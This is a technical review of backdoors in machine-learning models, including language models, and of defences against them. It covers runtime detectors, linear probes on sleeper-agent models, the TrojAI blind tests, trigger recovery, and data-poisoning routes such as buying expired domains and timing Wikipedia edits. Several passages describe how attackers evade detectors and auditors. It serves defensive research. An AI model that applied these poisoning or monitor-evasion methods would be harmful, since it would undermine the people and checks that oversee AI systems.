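Of the measures that ATLAS links to backdoor triggers, only Model Hardening relies on further training. It includes adversarial training on altered inputs, which may make image classifiers more vulnerable to backdoors. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that networks more resistant to adversarial examples were more vulnerable to backdoors. Adversarial training discourages a model from relying on faint details that a small alteration can change, so the model may come to rely more on a clear trigger, which predicts the label very well in poisoned data.

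Gao, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, found that the effect of adversarial training on backdoors depends on how the training images are altered. Altering their geometry gave notable protection against the common patch triggers, and a mixture of alterations protected against a wider range of attacks. In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues found that models learned the small BadNets patch unusually slowly, which they attribute to the random changes that developers routinely make to training images.

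Adversarial examples have been more useful for repairing a finished classifier. Researchers have observed that altering an image to cause any error tends to push a backdoored model towards the attacker's target class, whereas a clean model's errors are spread over many classes. SAU uses this link, and it was one of the two methods that outperformed ordinary fine-tuning in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*. Developers who followed MITRE's advice on hardening without checking which alterations suit which triggers could make their model easier to backdoor.

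## Spotting a trigger while the model is running

If checks before release miss a backdoor, the defender has another chance to catch it when someone uses the backdoor, because the trigger must then be in the model's input. Guidance for this stage includes both monitoring overall performance and checking individual inputs and outputs. Monitoring overall performance suits poisoning that makes a model worse, but a defender usually needs the individual checks to catch a backdoor.

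### Why averages miss a backdoor

In their 2025 data security sheet, ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies consider drift more likely when a model's performance changes slowly, and an attempt to compromise the model more likely when the change is abrupt and dramatic, because attackers often want quick, large effects. They cite no source for this rule.

Their reasoning fits sabotage better than backdoors. A backdoor planted during training is there from the first day, so there is no change to notice until the attacker uses it, and a single use barely moves an average. Suppose a classifier is right about 90% of inputs, and one input in 100,000 has a trigger that always makes it wrong. Its accuracy becomes

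$$0.99999\times 90\% + 0.00001\times 0\% = 89.9991\%$$

The backdoor lowers accuracy by 0.0009 percentage points. In a sample of 100,000 inputs, chance typically moves the measured accuracy by about 0.095 points, roughly a hundred times as much. The operator would have to check more than four billion outputs against known correct answers before the backdoor's effect was twice the size of the chance variation.

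Heavy use of a backdoor is easier to notice. If 2% of inputs contained the trigger, a target class that normally received 10% of the predictions would receive 11.8%. In a sample of 100,000, that increase is about 19 times the chance variation, so a simple threshold would catch it. But an attacker who wants one fraudulent loan approved has no reason to send thousands of triggered applications.

Abruptness is also an unreliable sign of an attack. The agencies' first example of drift is a data source that switches from miles to kilometres, which could happen overnight. An attacker who slowly poisons a model that keeps learning from new data would cause the gradual change that the rule attributes to drift. The agencies' remedy for drift includes regular retraining on the latest data, which would then give the model more poisoned data.

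### Blending images to expose a trigger

STRIP (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019), one of the methods in OWASP's AI Exchange, checks each input separately. It relies on the fact that a typical trigger works on any picture. If you blend a clean picture of an 8 with pictures of other digits, the model's answers become uncertain and vary from one blend to the next. But if the 8 has a trigger in the corner, the model keeps giving the attacker's answer whatever the other picture shows.

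The method blends the incoming image with *N* clean images, one at a time, and runs the blends through the model. It then calculates the average entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

$$H=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

Here *M* is the number of classes and *y*<sub>n,i</sub> is the probability the model gives class *i* for blend *n*. With ten classes, *H* is 0 if the model is certain about every blend and about 3.3 if it considers all ten equally likely for every blend. The formula measures how unsure the model is about each blend. It doesn't directly measure whether the model's answers differ between blends, but the two occurred together in the experiments.

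The defender needs only clean images to set the threshold. For one backdoored CIFAR-10 model, the entropy of clean images averaged 0.97, with a standard deviation of 0.30. A threshold of 0.28 would wrongly flag about 1% of clean images. The triggered images all had entropy below 0.00000001, far under that threshold.

Gao and colleagues tested five combinations of dataset and trigger, with 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images in each. At a false positive rate of 1%, STRIP detected every triggered image in four of the tests and 98.15% in the other. It also detected a cartoon that covered the whole picture, while Neural Cleanse can miss triggers that large. STRIP works through an interface as long as the provider reveals the class probabilities. On traffic signs, ten blends were enough, and they added about 6 milliseconds to a prediction that normally took under 5.

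Detecting a trigger also gives the defender a triggered input, which developers lack when they try to remove a backdoor by ordinary fine-tuning.

STRIP is much weaker when the trigger works only on some classes, because blending can then disrupt the backdoor. Gao and colleagues planted a trigger that made a model classify images from seven CIFAR-10 classes as "horse" 98.2% of the time but rarely affected images of ships or trucks. They concluded that STRIP is not effective against such triggers, although a defender who already had some triggered images could see a difference in entropy.

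They also designed an attack on their own method. They added blends of triggered images to the training data with random labels, so that the model learned to be uncertain about them. The backdoor still worked 99.95% of the time, and triggered images no longer had unusually low entropy. But the entropy of clean images rose above 3.0, which a defender who checked them would notice. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) later presented an attack that kept the entropy of clean and triggered images nearly identical without making it abnormally high.

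### Removing odd words from text

Input restoration, which MITRE also recommends, is meant to disrupt the trigger rather than detect it. Mild image compression would probably not disable the BadNets experiment's Post-it note trigger, which still worked in a photograph of a real sign.

For text, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, proposed deleting words that don't seem to belong. Their method uses GPT-2, a small public language model, to measure the sentence's perplexity, then removes each word in turn and measures it again. *MSDT* (2022) gives the score for word *i* as

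$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

where *p*<sub>0</sub> is the perplexity of the whole sentence and *p*<sub>i</sub> is its perplexity without that word. Suppose "The acting was cf superb" has a perplexity of 600, which falls to 80 without "cf" and rises to 650 without "superb". The scores are 520 for "cf" and −50 for "superb", so the filter deletes "cf" and passes on a normal sentence. The numbers are invented, but "cf" is a common trigger in experiments. The defender needs no access to the suspect model.

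ONION was designed to catch single words that stand out, and attackers can easily avoid those. In *BadPre* (2021), it removed a lone trigger word precisely but failed in most sentences when two trigger words were side by side, probably because removing either one still leaves a sentence that reads oddly. A trigger made of natural language may contain no odd word. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) used ONION to clean inputs to a news classifier and found that one attack still succeeded 26% to 50% of the time, a second at least 98% of the time and a third 100% of the time.

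Another text defence, RAP, is closer to STRIP because it also relies on the trigger outweighing everything else in the input. In *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022), the defender adds a chosen word that sharply lowers the model's confidence on clean text. If the confidence hardly changes, the text probably contains a trigger.

### Reading the model's activations

A defender with the weights can examine the model's activations as it runs. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) tested this on the sleeper-agent models, which had kept their backdoors through safety training. It used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether the model is about to misbehave.

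To build it, they took a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and paired it once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They recorded the model's activations for both versions and used the difference as a direction, *w*. The score for a new prompt is

$$s = w\cdot h$$

where *h* is the model's activations on that prompt. A high score means that the activations lie towards the "yes" side. The question mentions neither the trigger nor the hidden behaviour, so a defender could write it without knowing anything about the backdoor.

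The probes had an AUROC above 0.99, and the same generic questions worked well across several base models and triggers. A reader commenting on *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* pointed out that Mallen and colleagues had found something similar in models trained to give false answers when a trigger word appeared.

The Anthropic researchers cautioned that they had planted the backdoors themselves, so the probes might not work on a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* supports that caution with evidence that such probes do not generalise to models that learn to mislead people as a side effect of training.

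That limit matters less here, because real backdoors are also planted on purpose. A bigger concern is that the sleeper-agent models were not trained to evade a probe. An attacker who controls the training could try to make activations similar on triggered and clean prompts, much as attackers on STRIP matched the entropies of triggered and clean inputs.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, suggest that the earlier success may also reflect test models that were too simple. They trained probes on honest and deceptive statements and tested them on more realistic deception by Llama 3.3 70B. The probes achieved AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999, but the researchers still considered them too weak to be a robust defence. The tests involved deception without a hidden trigger, so they are only indirect evidence about backdoors.

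### Watching a language model's output

Customers who use a language model through an API can't read its activations, but some providers reveal the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. *DualSentinel* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses these probabilities to look for text that the model produces with unusually high certainty. The entropy of the next-token probabilities normally rises and falls as a model writes, but when a backdoor makes it output a fixed sentence, the entropy drops almost to zero and stays there.

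DualSentinel averages the entropy over the last five tokens. If the average stays steady and below 0.01 for six steps in a row, the detector stops the answer. A shorter run also counts if the answer ends first. Entropy can be just as low when a model recites a proverb or a well-known fact, so the detector runs the prompt again with an instruction to reimagine the request creatively. An ordinary answer should change, while a triggered model should repeat the same sentence. This second check at least halved the false positive rate, which had been above 14%.

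Pang and colleagues planted backdoors in two 7-billion-parameter models and compared DualSentinel with six other detectors. The table shows some of the results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on general instructions. ConfGuard, a detector from 2025, flags any run of ten tokens that each have a probability above 99%.

| Detector | One-word trigger caught | Two-word trigger caught | Two-word trigger with a very short hidden output caught | Clean prompts flagged |
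|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONION | 86% | 6% | 4% | About 1% |
| STRIP | 98% | 98% | 93% | 48–81% |
| ConfGuard | 100% | 100% | 0% | 20–21% |
| DualSentinel | 100% | 100% | 80% | 6–7% |

STRIP caught most triggers but was unusable because it flagged about half or more of the clean prompts. A language model often gives much the same answer after small changes to a clean prompt, so a stable answer is weak evidence of a trigger. ONION caught only 1% of triggers that were whole sentences. Its settings also transferred badly to the tests on Llama 2, where it flagged about 99% of the same kind of clean prompts. This is odd because ONION never uses the suspect model, but differences in how the prompts were formatted may explain it.

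DualSentinel was the best of the four overall, and it added less than 2% to the time for a clean prompt in most tests. But its false positive rate across the backdoor tests was about 5% to 13%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper calling it "near-zero". Pang and colleagues didn't test an adaptive attacker. Like BAIT, DualSentinel relies on the hidden output being a fixed text, so an obvious way to evade it would be to train the model on many wordings of that output.

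### Checking the written reasoning

Many newer language models write out their reasoning before they answer. *TraceGuard* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate small model to audit that reasoning. The auditor labels each step as supported or unsupported by the question and earlier steps, and flags the answer if any step is unsupported. For example, a backdoored coding assistant might write, without grounds, that a memory check is redundant, then leave it out.

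The auditor runs on the defender's own hardware and needs the suspect model's full written reasoning but not its weights. Guo and colleagues trained it on 4,000 labelled examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for labelling each step correctly. They tested it on 4,100 other examples covering arithmetic, common sense and symbolic puzzles. A version with 4 billion parameters had an average F1 score of 93.5%, even though a verdict counted as correct only if every step's label was correct too. A model five times the size without this training scored between 32% and 42%, depending on the type of attack. Three trained auditors had false positive rates of 7%, 12% and 14%.

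The training does not transfer reliably to new subjects. When Guo and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter auditor only on common-sense questions, its score on symbolic puzzles fell by 48 points. A company that wants to audit legal or medical reasoning would therefore need to test the auditor on that material first.

Unlike Pang and colleagues, they tested adaptive attackers. When the auditor caught corrupted reasoning, another language model rewrote it, with up to 20 attempts and only the auditor's verdict as feedback. The rewrites eventually got past the trained auditors in 27% to 38% of cases, compared with 80% to 88% for the same models without the training. An attack that could also use the auditor's gradients succeeded only 1% to 2% of the time. It did worse despite having more information, so it was probably a poor attack, and 27% to 38% is the better guide to how often trained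 auditors can be evaded.

The auditor can't check reasoning that the model doesn't write down, and some of the sleeper-agent models misbehaved without writing any. Even when a model does write out its reasoning, the provider may show customers only a summary of it.

False alarms are as much of a problem for these detectors as for a repository's scanner. If one request in 100,000 contains a trigger, a detector with a 7% false positive rate raises about 7,000 false alarms for every real attack. An operator might therefore run the detector only before an agent takes a risky action.

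## Blind contests and red-team exercises

Most researchers who propose a backdoor detector also plant the backdoors they test it on. They know which models are backdoored and what the triggers are, so they can adjust the detector until it does well, even without meaning to. In a blind test, someone with no stake in the detector's success makes the models and keeps the answers secret, so the designers can't tune the detector to the test.

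The difficulty of a blind test depends on which backdoors the organisers plant. They choose backdoors to challenge every entrant, whereas an adaptive attacker would design one to defeat a particular detector.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

The largest series of blind tests comes from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. IARPA paid several teams to build detectors, and NIST ran the tests. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models for the programme, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged in size from malware classifiers with a few layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

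Each round covered one task. NIST published some models with the answers for teams to develop on, and usually kept two more sets hidden. Teams submitted finished software, which NIST ran on the first hidden set without an internet connection. They could submit about twice a day, so they might have improved their scores by trial and error. NIST used the second hidden set to check for this. In the image round NIST examined most closely, entries did about equally well on both hidden sets, although they often did better on the published models.

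The triggers became more varied. The first were coloured polygons on pictures of traffic signs. Later ones worked only on one class of sign or in one part of the picture, and some were colour filters over the whole image. In one game, an agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal without stepping in lava. The backdoored agents walked into the lava when they saw five lava squares in the shape of a cross.

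NIST first scored detectors by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. A detector that gives a clean model a 90% chance of having a backdoor gets a penalty of 2.3, while a 99.9% chance gets 6.9. Teams responded by adjusting their detectors' confidence. The entry with the best cross-entropy in one round output only two probabilities, 0 and 0.92. Its AUROC was 0.958, while another entry with a worse cross-entropy had an AUROC of 0.992. NIST later made AUROC its main measure because it depends only on how well a detector separates backdoored models from clean ones.

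The table shows the best AUROC reported for each type of model. It leaves out a set of simple linear classifiers, whose results come from a separate analysis.

| Type of model | Hidden test models per round | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, 2020–2022 | 100–288 | 0.91–0.96 |
| Object detectors, 2022–2023 | 144–185 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Text models for single tasks, 2021–2023 | 240–504 | 0.92–0.99 |
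| Game-playing agents, 2023 | 238–296 | 1.00 |
| Malware classifiers for PDF and Android files, 2022–2023 | 120 | 0.99 |
| Network-traffic classifiers, February 2024 | 48 | 0.72 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |
| Large language models, October 2024 | 136 | Below 0.6 |

These are good results for a blind test, apart from those on network traffic and the later language models. But the perfect score in April 2024 came from only 12 models, about half of them clean. A detector that wrongly flags 39% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none out of six.

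The backdoors in that round were also unusually easy to find. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a model that had learned it would complete the phrase when given the first word. The hidden outputs were fixed sentences, which suited BAIT because it searches for the attacker's output.

NIST then designed backdoors with less predictable outputs. When triggered, a model would answer the user's question correctly and then move into an advertisement for an invented product related to the question. The models made up advertisements that were not in their training data, so detectors had no fixed sentence to search for. This probably helps explain why detectors did little better than guessing in October 2024.

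### New backdoors and weaker ones

NIST also tested the detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on the models from the other two. Several detectors that did well in their own round did poorly in the others. One team's detectors worked better across rounds with each new round, and its last ones did well on models from the first of the three rounds and reasonably well on those from the second. Experience with more kinds of backdoor seems to have helped. Adapting a method from images to text took much more work, and IARPA concludes that detectors often fail when moved between such different types of model.

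The official tests included only backdoors that worked reliably. Researchers on the programme later tried the detectors on models that NIST had left out because their backdoors were too weak. Detection was only slightly worse for models that answer questions about a text, where the median detector's AUROC fell by less than 0.05.

The April 2024 round, which covered language models, required every trigger to work at least 95% of the time. The researchers then ran the four leading detectors, all with perfect scores, on 12 models whose triggers were less reliable than that. Results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. A less reliable backdoor may be good enough for an attacker who can try the trigger many times.

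Small choices in how testers plant a backdoor can affect detection as much as the backdoor's strength does. In another experiment on language models, researchers trained probes to detect active backdoors from a model's activations. The probes' best AUROC averaged 0.998 when the hidden output had always come straight after the trigger in training, but only 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. A single detection rate for "language models" is therefore of little use unless the tester also describes the backdoors.

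### Repairs under the same conditions

TrojAI ran two rounds on removing backdoors, with a score called fidelity:

$$\text{Fidelity}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

A repair that cuts the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 20% and keeps 95% of the model's accuracy scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. For clean models the first factor is set to 1, so a method that does nothing to them scores 1.

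NIST measured the accuracy of language models with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. On a leaderboard from late 2024, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and the backdoors still worked 66% of the time on average after its repairs. Another entry cut that to 41%, but its repaired models scored 25% on MMLU, so they had lost the knowledge it tests. These results are much worse than those in recent papers on repairing language models, in which the designers of the defences chose the backdoors themselves. IARPA calls complete removal of backdoors an unsolved problem.

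### Why simple linear classifiers did well

Some of the best results in these contests came from a method that never runs the suspect model. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a detector that puts all of a model's weights into one long list *t* and estimates the probability of a backdoor as

$$\hat{y}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot t+b)}}$$

The detector learns *w* and *b* from models already labelled as clean or backdoored. Each entry in *w* sets how strongly one weight in the suspect model counts towards a verdict of "backdoored". To make this practical, the researchers kept only the 1,000 or so most informative weights. If a clean reference model was available, they subtracted its weights first.

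Across six TrojAI rounds, the basic version had an AUROC of at least 0.96 in four and 0.89 in another. In the remaining round, which used object detectors, it scored 0.52, while the best other method reached 0.93.

The researchers also used data from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, which supplied 250 labelled models for each of four image datasets. Each model started from different random weights. Two networks trained this way can do the same job with their neurons in a different order, so the same position in their lists of weights can mean different things. Sorting the weights by size within each layer made the lists comparable.

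| Dataset in the 2022 challenge | AUROC without sorting | AUROC with sorting |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |

The labels for the official blind test were not public, so these figures come from models the researchers had set aside from the 250.

The contests suited such a crude method because the organisers planted backdoors in large batches, using much the same procedure each time, and published labelled examples from each batch. A classifier could learn the traces this procedure left in the weights without identifying a trigger. Someone who downloads a model from a stranger doesn't have hundreds of that stranger's other models, labelled as clean or backdoored, to train such a classifier on.

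In a separate experiment on pictures of clothing, the classifier reached an AUROC of up to 0.99 on a type of trigger that was missing from its training models, so it had learned more than the look of one trigger. But the same researchers made both the training models and the test models. They acknowledge that the method needs enough representative training models, and that a backdoor may be very hard to find in the weights of a model with much more capacity than its task requires. TrojAI likewise found that weight analysis became much less effective on large models.

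Weight analysis could still suit a repository that hosts thousands of fine-tuned versions of one base model. TrojAI's testers found that this analysis was much easier when models shared a starting point. The repository would have to plant backdoors in its own copies to get labelled examples for training a detector, and the detector might miss backdoors planted in other ways.

### Recovering the planted trigger

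The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge gave teams backdoored language models and the malicious sentences the models would produce, and asked them to work out the triggers. This is easier than defending a model in practice, because a defender rarely knows the hidden output.

The organisers used two scores. Recall measured how closely the proposed triggers resembled the planted ones. The other, REASR, was the share of proposed triggers that produced the malicious sentence, whether or not they resembled the planted ones. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) compares several methods on the challenge's models:

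| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 0.14 | – |
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, best run | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The best run found inputs that worked almost every time, but they were hardly ever the planted triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that other entrants had the same difficulty, and that the top methods reached a recall of about 0.16. Even random sentences have a recall of 0.14, because short phrases share some words by chance. The paper questions whether defenders can recover planted triggers at all from the outputs alone.

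Finding a substitute for the real trigger that produces the malicious sentence is weak evidence of a backdoor unless the same search fails on a clean model, because optimisation can often make a clean language model produce a chosen sentence too. A filter that blocks the substitute would still let the real trigger through. Training the model to ignore the substitute may not help either, as the adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* showed.

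Other contests have given teams a similar head start by telling them what the trigger would do. *Competition Report* (2024) covers one held at SaTML, a conference on trustworthy machine learning, on safety-trained versions of LLaMA-7B. Teams looked for a universal jailbreak trigger, which makes a model comply with harmful requests of any kind. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) describes a contest on models that write code. Teams practised on five known pairs of trigger and malicious code, then received the malicious code from tens of new pairs and had to find the triggers. This contest used the same two scores as the 2023 challenge, so a team could again do well on one and badly on the other.

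### How many triggers a red team can try

OWASP and MITRE both recommend red-teaming against poisoned models. If the testers have no clue to the trigger, they face an enormous search. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has

$$100{,}000^3=(10^5)^3=10^{15}$$

possible triggers of exactly three tokens. At 1,000 attempts a second, trying them all would take about 32,000 years, and each additional token would make the search 100,000 times longer.

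Random attempts can show that working triggers are rare, but not that there are none. If a fraction *q* of all three-token strings activates the backdoor, the chance that *n* random attempts all miss is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. After a million failures, a tester can be about 95% confident that *q* is below three in a million, but there could still be almost three billion working triggers.

Some backdoors are much easier to find. In the very small model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, one token of the trigger was often enough to activate the backdoor. A tester could find such a backdoor by trying every token in the vocabulary, which takes only 100,000 attempts, with a few repeats. A trigger that is a topic or a date may also come up in ordinary testing. Red-teaming is therefore better at finding broad triggers than exact ones, and an attacker who expects it can choose an exact one.

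### Tools and people looking for planted backdoors

Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, tested a low-effort way to guide the search. They fine-tuned six open-weight models with 3 to 15 billion parameters to name an attack, such as "data exfiltration", after requests like "show my login credentials". They then tried 20 everyday prompts on each model, including "Tell me a joke" and "How do I make coffee?"

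Sending each prompt ten times exposed a backdoor in only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model. The prompt that worked was "I lost my credentials can you help", which resembles the triggers. The researchers' own method sends the model's answer back to it as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. This worked in 23 of the 120 combinations and exposed backdoors in all six models except Gemma 3.

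Much of this success comes from how the researchers trained the models. Backdoor examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, so most of the user messages were triggers. When the model received its own output as a user message, it tended to write more text like the user messages it was trained on, until it produced a trigger and responded to it. Hasan and Hossain point out that realistic attacks poison perhaps 1% to 3% of the data, and that their method could be much less effective at that level.

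The method also wrongly flagged two conversations with an unmodified Llama 3.2, both of which had drifted to surveillance. That is a small share of the messages, but a defender who rejects a model after one alarm would have rejected one of the six clean models. Stopping after four steps removed both false alarms and still exposed the same five models. But the researchers chose that limit after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on new models. They also knew which words would reveal the hidden behaviour, whereas a red team might not recognise a slanted opinion or a subtle flaw in code as a sign of a backdoor.

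People have trouble recognising triggers even when software reconstructs them. A 2024 contest at SaTML used an image classifier with 16 backdoors. The entrants knew about 12 of them. Each team produced pictures of the triggers, and 100 people tried to identify each trigger from a list of eight options. The entry that came second, FEUD, reconstructs a trigger and then uses an image generator to make it look more natural. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* gives FEUD's results on the 12 known backdoors.

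| Type of trigger | Share of people who identified it, for each trigger | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, such as a smiley face | 92%, 82%, 45%, 17% | 59% |
| Style, such as wood grain | 27%, 13%, 5%, 5% | 12.5% |
| Everyday object, such as a fork | 88%, 85%, 76%, 3% | 63% |

Guessing among eight options would be right 12.5% of the time, so the pictures of style triggers gave people no help on average. Most other entrants also did badly on style triggers. FEUD's designers built it mainly for patches. The task was easier than red-teaming an unknown model, because the entrants knew the triggers in advance and the people judging the pictures chose from a short list.

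### What a clean result is worth

A red team that finds a working trigger has strong evidence of a backdoor, especially if the same phrase has no effect on the base model. The team can also show what the backdoor does and how reliably it works, which most scanners can't do.

The value of a red team finding nothing depends on how often it would have found a backdoor if there had been one. Suppose 1% of the models a company considers have backdoors. If its red team catches 60% of them and raises no false alarms, a model that passes still has about a 0.4% chance of having one. If the team catches only 5%, the chance is about 0.95%, almost the same as before the exercise. These rates are invented, and few companies would know the real ones for their own models and red teams.

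A company could estimate its team's detection rate the way NIST tested detectors. A separate group would plant backdoors in some copies of a model, mix them with clean copies and keep the answers secret. Some of the backdoors should have exact triggers and varying outputs, since contestants struggled most with these. The estimate would apply only to backdoors like the planted ones, but an auditor could compare it with other teams' results. IARPA recommends that organisations have a dedicated red team or certification body test models before using them in critical systems. Such a body could run these exercises for companies that can't make their own backdoored models.

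## Provenance, hashes and signatures in real supply chains

Tests of a finished model can miss a backdoor, so the guidance also advises organisations to control where their data and models come from. Researchers have measured how hashes, signatures and component lists work in real datasets and repositories. But most of these methods detect changes to files, and an attacker can plant a backdoor without changing a file that anyone has checked.

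### What a hash and a signature prove

Suppose a company trains a traffic-sign classifier and publishes it as a file. It computes the file's hash with a function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The company signs the hash with a private key that only it holds. A customer recomputes the hash from the downloaded file and checks the signature with the company's public key.

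If the check passes, the customer has exactly the file that the company signed. Google (2025) describes the purpose of its model-signing library similarly. An attacker who broke into the download site and replaced the file couldn't produce a valid signature for the replacement.

Suppose some of the company's training images showed stop signs with a yellow square on them and were labelled "speed limit". Training on them put a backdoor in the weights before the company computed the hash. The file hasn't changed since, so the signature is valid and the customer installs a backdoored model that passed every check. A company that planted the backdoor itself, as in BadNets, would also sign the model with its own key.

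Each measure therefore has to be judged against a particular attacker. The last row of the table refers to schemes in which an auditor repeats parts of the training.

| Measure | Outsider poisons the training data | Trainer plants the backdoor | Someone alters the model after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the data | Stops changes made after hashing | No | No |
| Signature on the model | No | No, but shows who signed it | Yes, if users check it and the key is safe |
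| Provenance record or bill of materials | Helps to trace the poison later | No, since the trainer writes it | Only if it includes hashes that users check |
| Supplier's certificate | Covers known poison at best | No | No |
| Proof of training | No, if the poison is in the declared data | Yes, in small experiments | No |

A signature can still help after an attack. Google (2023) points out that a tampered model will either fail verification or lead investigators to whoever signed it.

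### Buying control of a dataset

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) provides the evidence behind the joint data security sheet's advice on hashes. Large image datasets are often lists of web addresses and captions, because storing the pictures would be expensive and could breach copyright or privacy. Each user downloads the pictures from the original sites, so anyone who buys the expired domain of one of those sites can replace its pictures.

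The researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets to see which had expired and were for sale. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 408 million images, for $60 a year. Older datasets had more expired domains, but even COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release, because collecting it had taken nearly a year. About 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000.

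To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains for each one and logged the requests, returning only error messages. They counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's pictures on those domains, and if at least half of its requests to the domains were for that dataset. By this strict test, an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

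They then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. The owner of a domain can change the images but not the captions, so they chose images whose captions already suited the attack. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the trained model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. In another test, replacing the same number made an image safety filter flag a chosen image more than 90% of the time.

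Neither attack used a trigger, so by NIST's definitions both were targeted poisoning rather than backdoors. An attacker could plant a backdoor by the same route, but the experiment doesn't show how many images that would take. The researchers also checked two of the datasets for signs that someone had already poisoned them this way and found none. The closest case was a speculator whose newly bought domain returned an advertisement in place of every image.

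### Timing an edit to a Wikipedia snapshot

Carlini and colleagues' other attack needs no purchase. Wikipedia's editors often revert vandalism within minutes, but AI developers train on snapshots, which keep whatever was on a page when Wikipedia copied it. The English edition starts a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month and copies articles in order of their ID numbers, which takes nearly a day. The pace hardly changes, so an attacker can estimate when the next snapshot will reach article *i*:

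$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

Here *t*<sub>0</sub> is the time the snapshot starts, *t*<sub>i</sub> is the time it copies the article, and "prev" marks the same times for the previous snapshot. If the last snapshot copied an article nine hours after it started, the next one should reach that article after about nine hours too.

Most predictions were within 30 minutes of the researchers' best estimate of the true time. The researchers also measured how fast editors had reverted edits over 18 months, and about 32% of reversions took more than an hour. From these results, they estimated that at least 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would get into a snapshot. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were more vulnerable than English, and the highest estimate was 25.3%. The researchers made no edits themselves, and they expect that edit limits and account bans would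 keep a real attacker well below these figures.

Hashes can't stop this attack, so Carlini and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia copy articles in random order so that an attacker can't time the edit. Editors take about 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so if the copying took 24 hours, roughly 90% of articles (1 − 2.5/24) would be safe.

Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections from trusted moderators. The researchers estimate that this would remove 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait. Both fixes depend on somebody noticing that an edit is malicious, which is less likely if the poison reads like an ordinary sentence. Wikimedia, which runs the site, acknowledged the vulnerability, and the joint sheet recommends both fixes.

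### What hash checks cost in lost data

To defend against the expired-domain attack, Carlini and colleagues propose that a dataset's maintainer publish a hash of every picture and that the downloader discard any picture that doesn't match. Few recommendations in the frameworks have such direct evidence. The researchers showed that the attack was feasible on datasets in regular use, and the check stops it whatever the poisoned pictures look like. Knowing about the check doesn't help an attacker who can't break the hash function.

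Hashes protect a dataset only if the maintainer is honest and computes them before an attacker changes the pictures. Hashes added years after the dataset was collected protect only against later changes.

The check also discards a lot of harmless data. Carlini and colleagues had an original copy of Conceptual Captions 3M, a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images. Of these, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. Websites often resize or re-encode images, which changes the hash completely. A strict check would have discarded about 62% of the available images to keep out an attacker who might control a fraction of 1%. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match it.

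The researchers contacted the datasets' maintainers, who then began to publish SHA-256 hashes for six datasets: LAION-400M, three parts of LAION-5B and two versions of Conceptual Captions. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests they logged. But three large datasets released after the first version of the paper did not include hashes.

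Publishing hashes helps only if someone checks them. Two older face datasets had hashes, but among the six most popular download scripts for each, only one script verified them.

Freshly crawled web pages are harder to verify because there is no earlier, trusted copy to compare them with. A hash computed during the crawl can only show whether a page has changed since then, so the 250 poisoned documents from Souly and colleagues' experiments would all have valid hashes if they were already on the web. Hashing therefore protects known files, but much of the text for language models comes from crawls such as Common Crawl.

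### Who signs models

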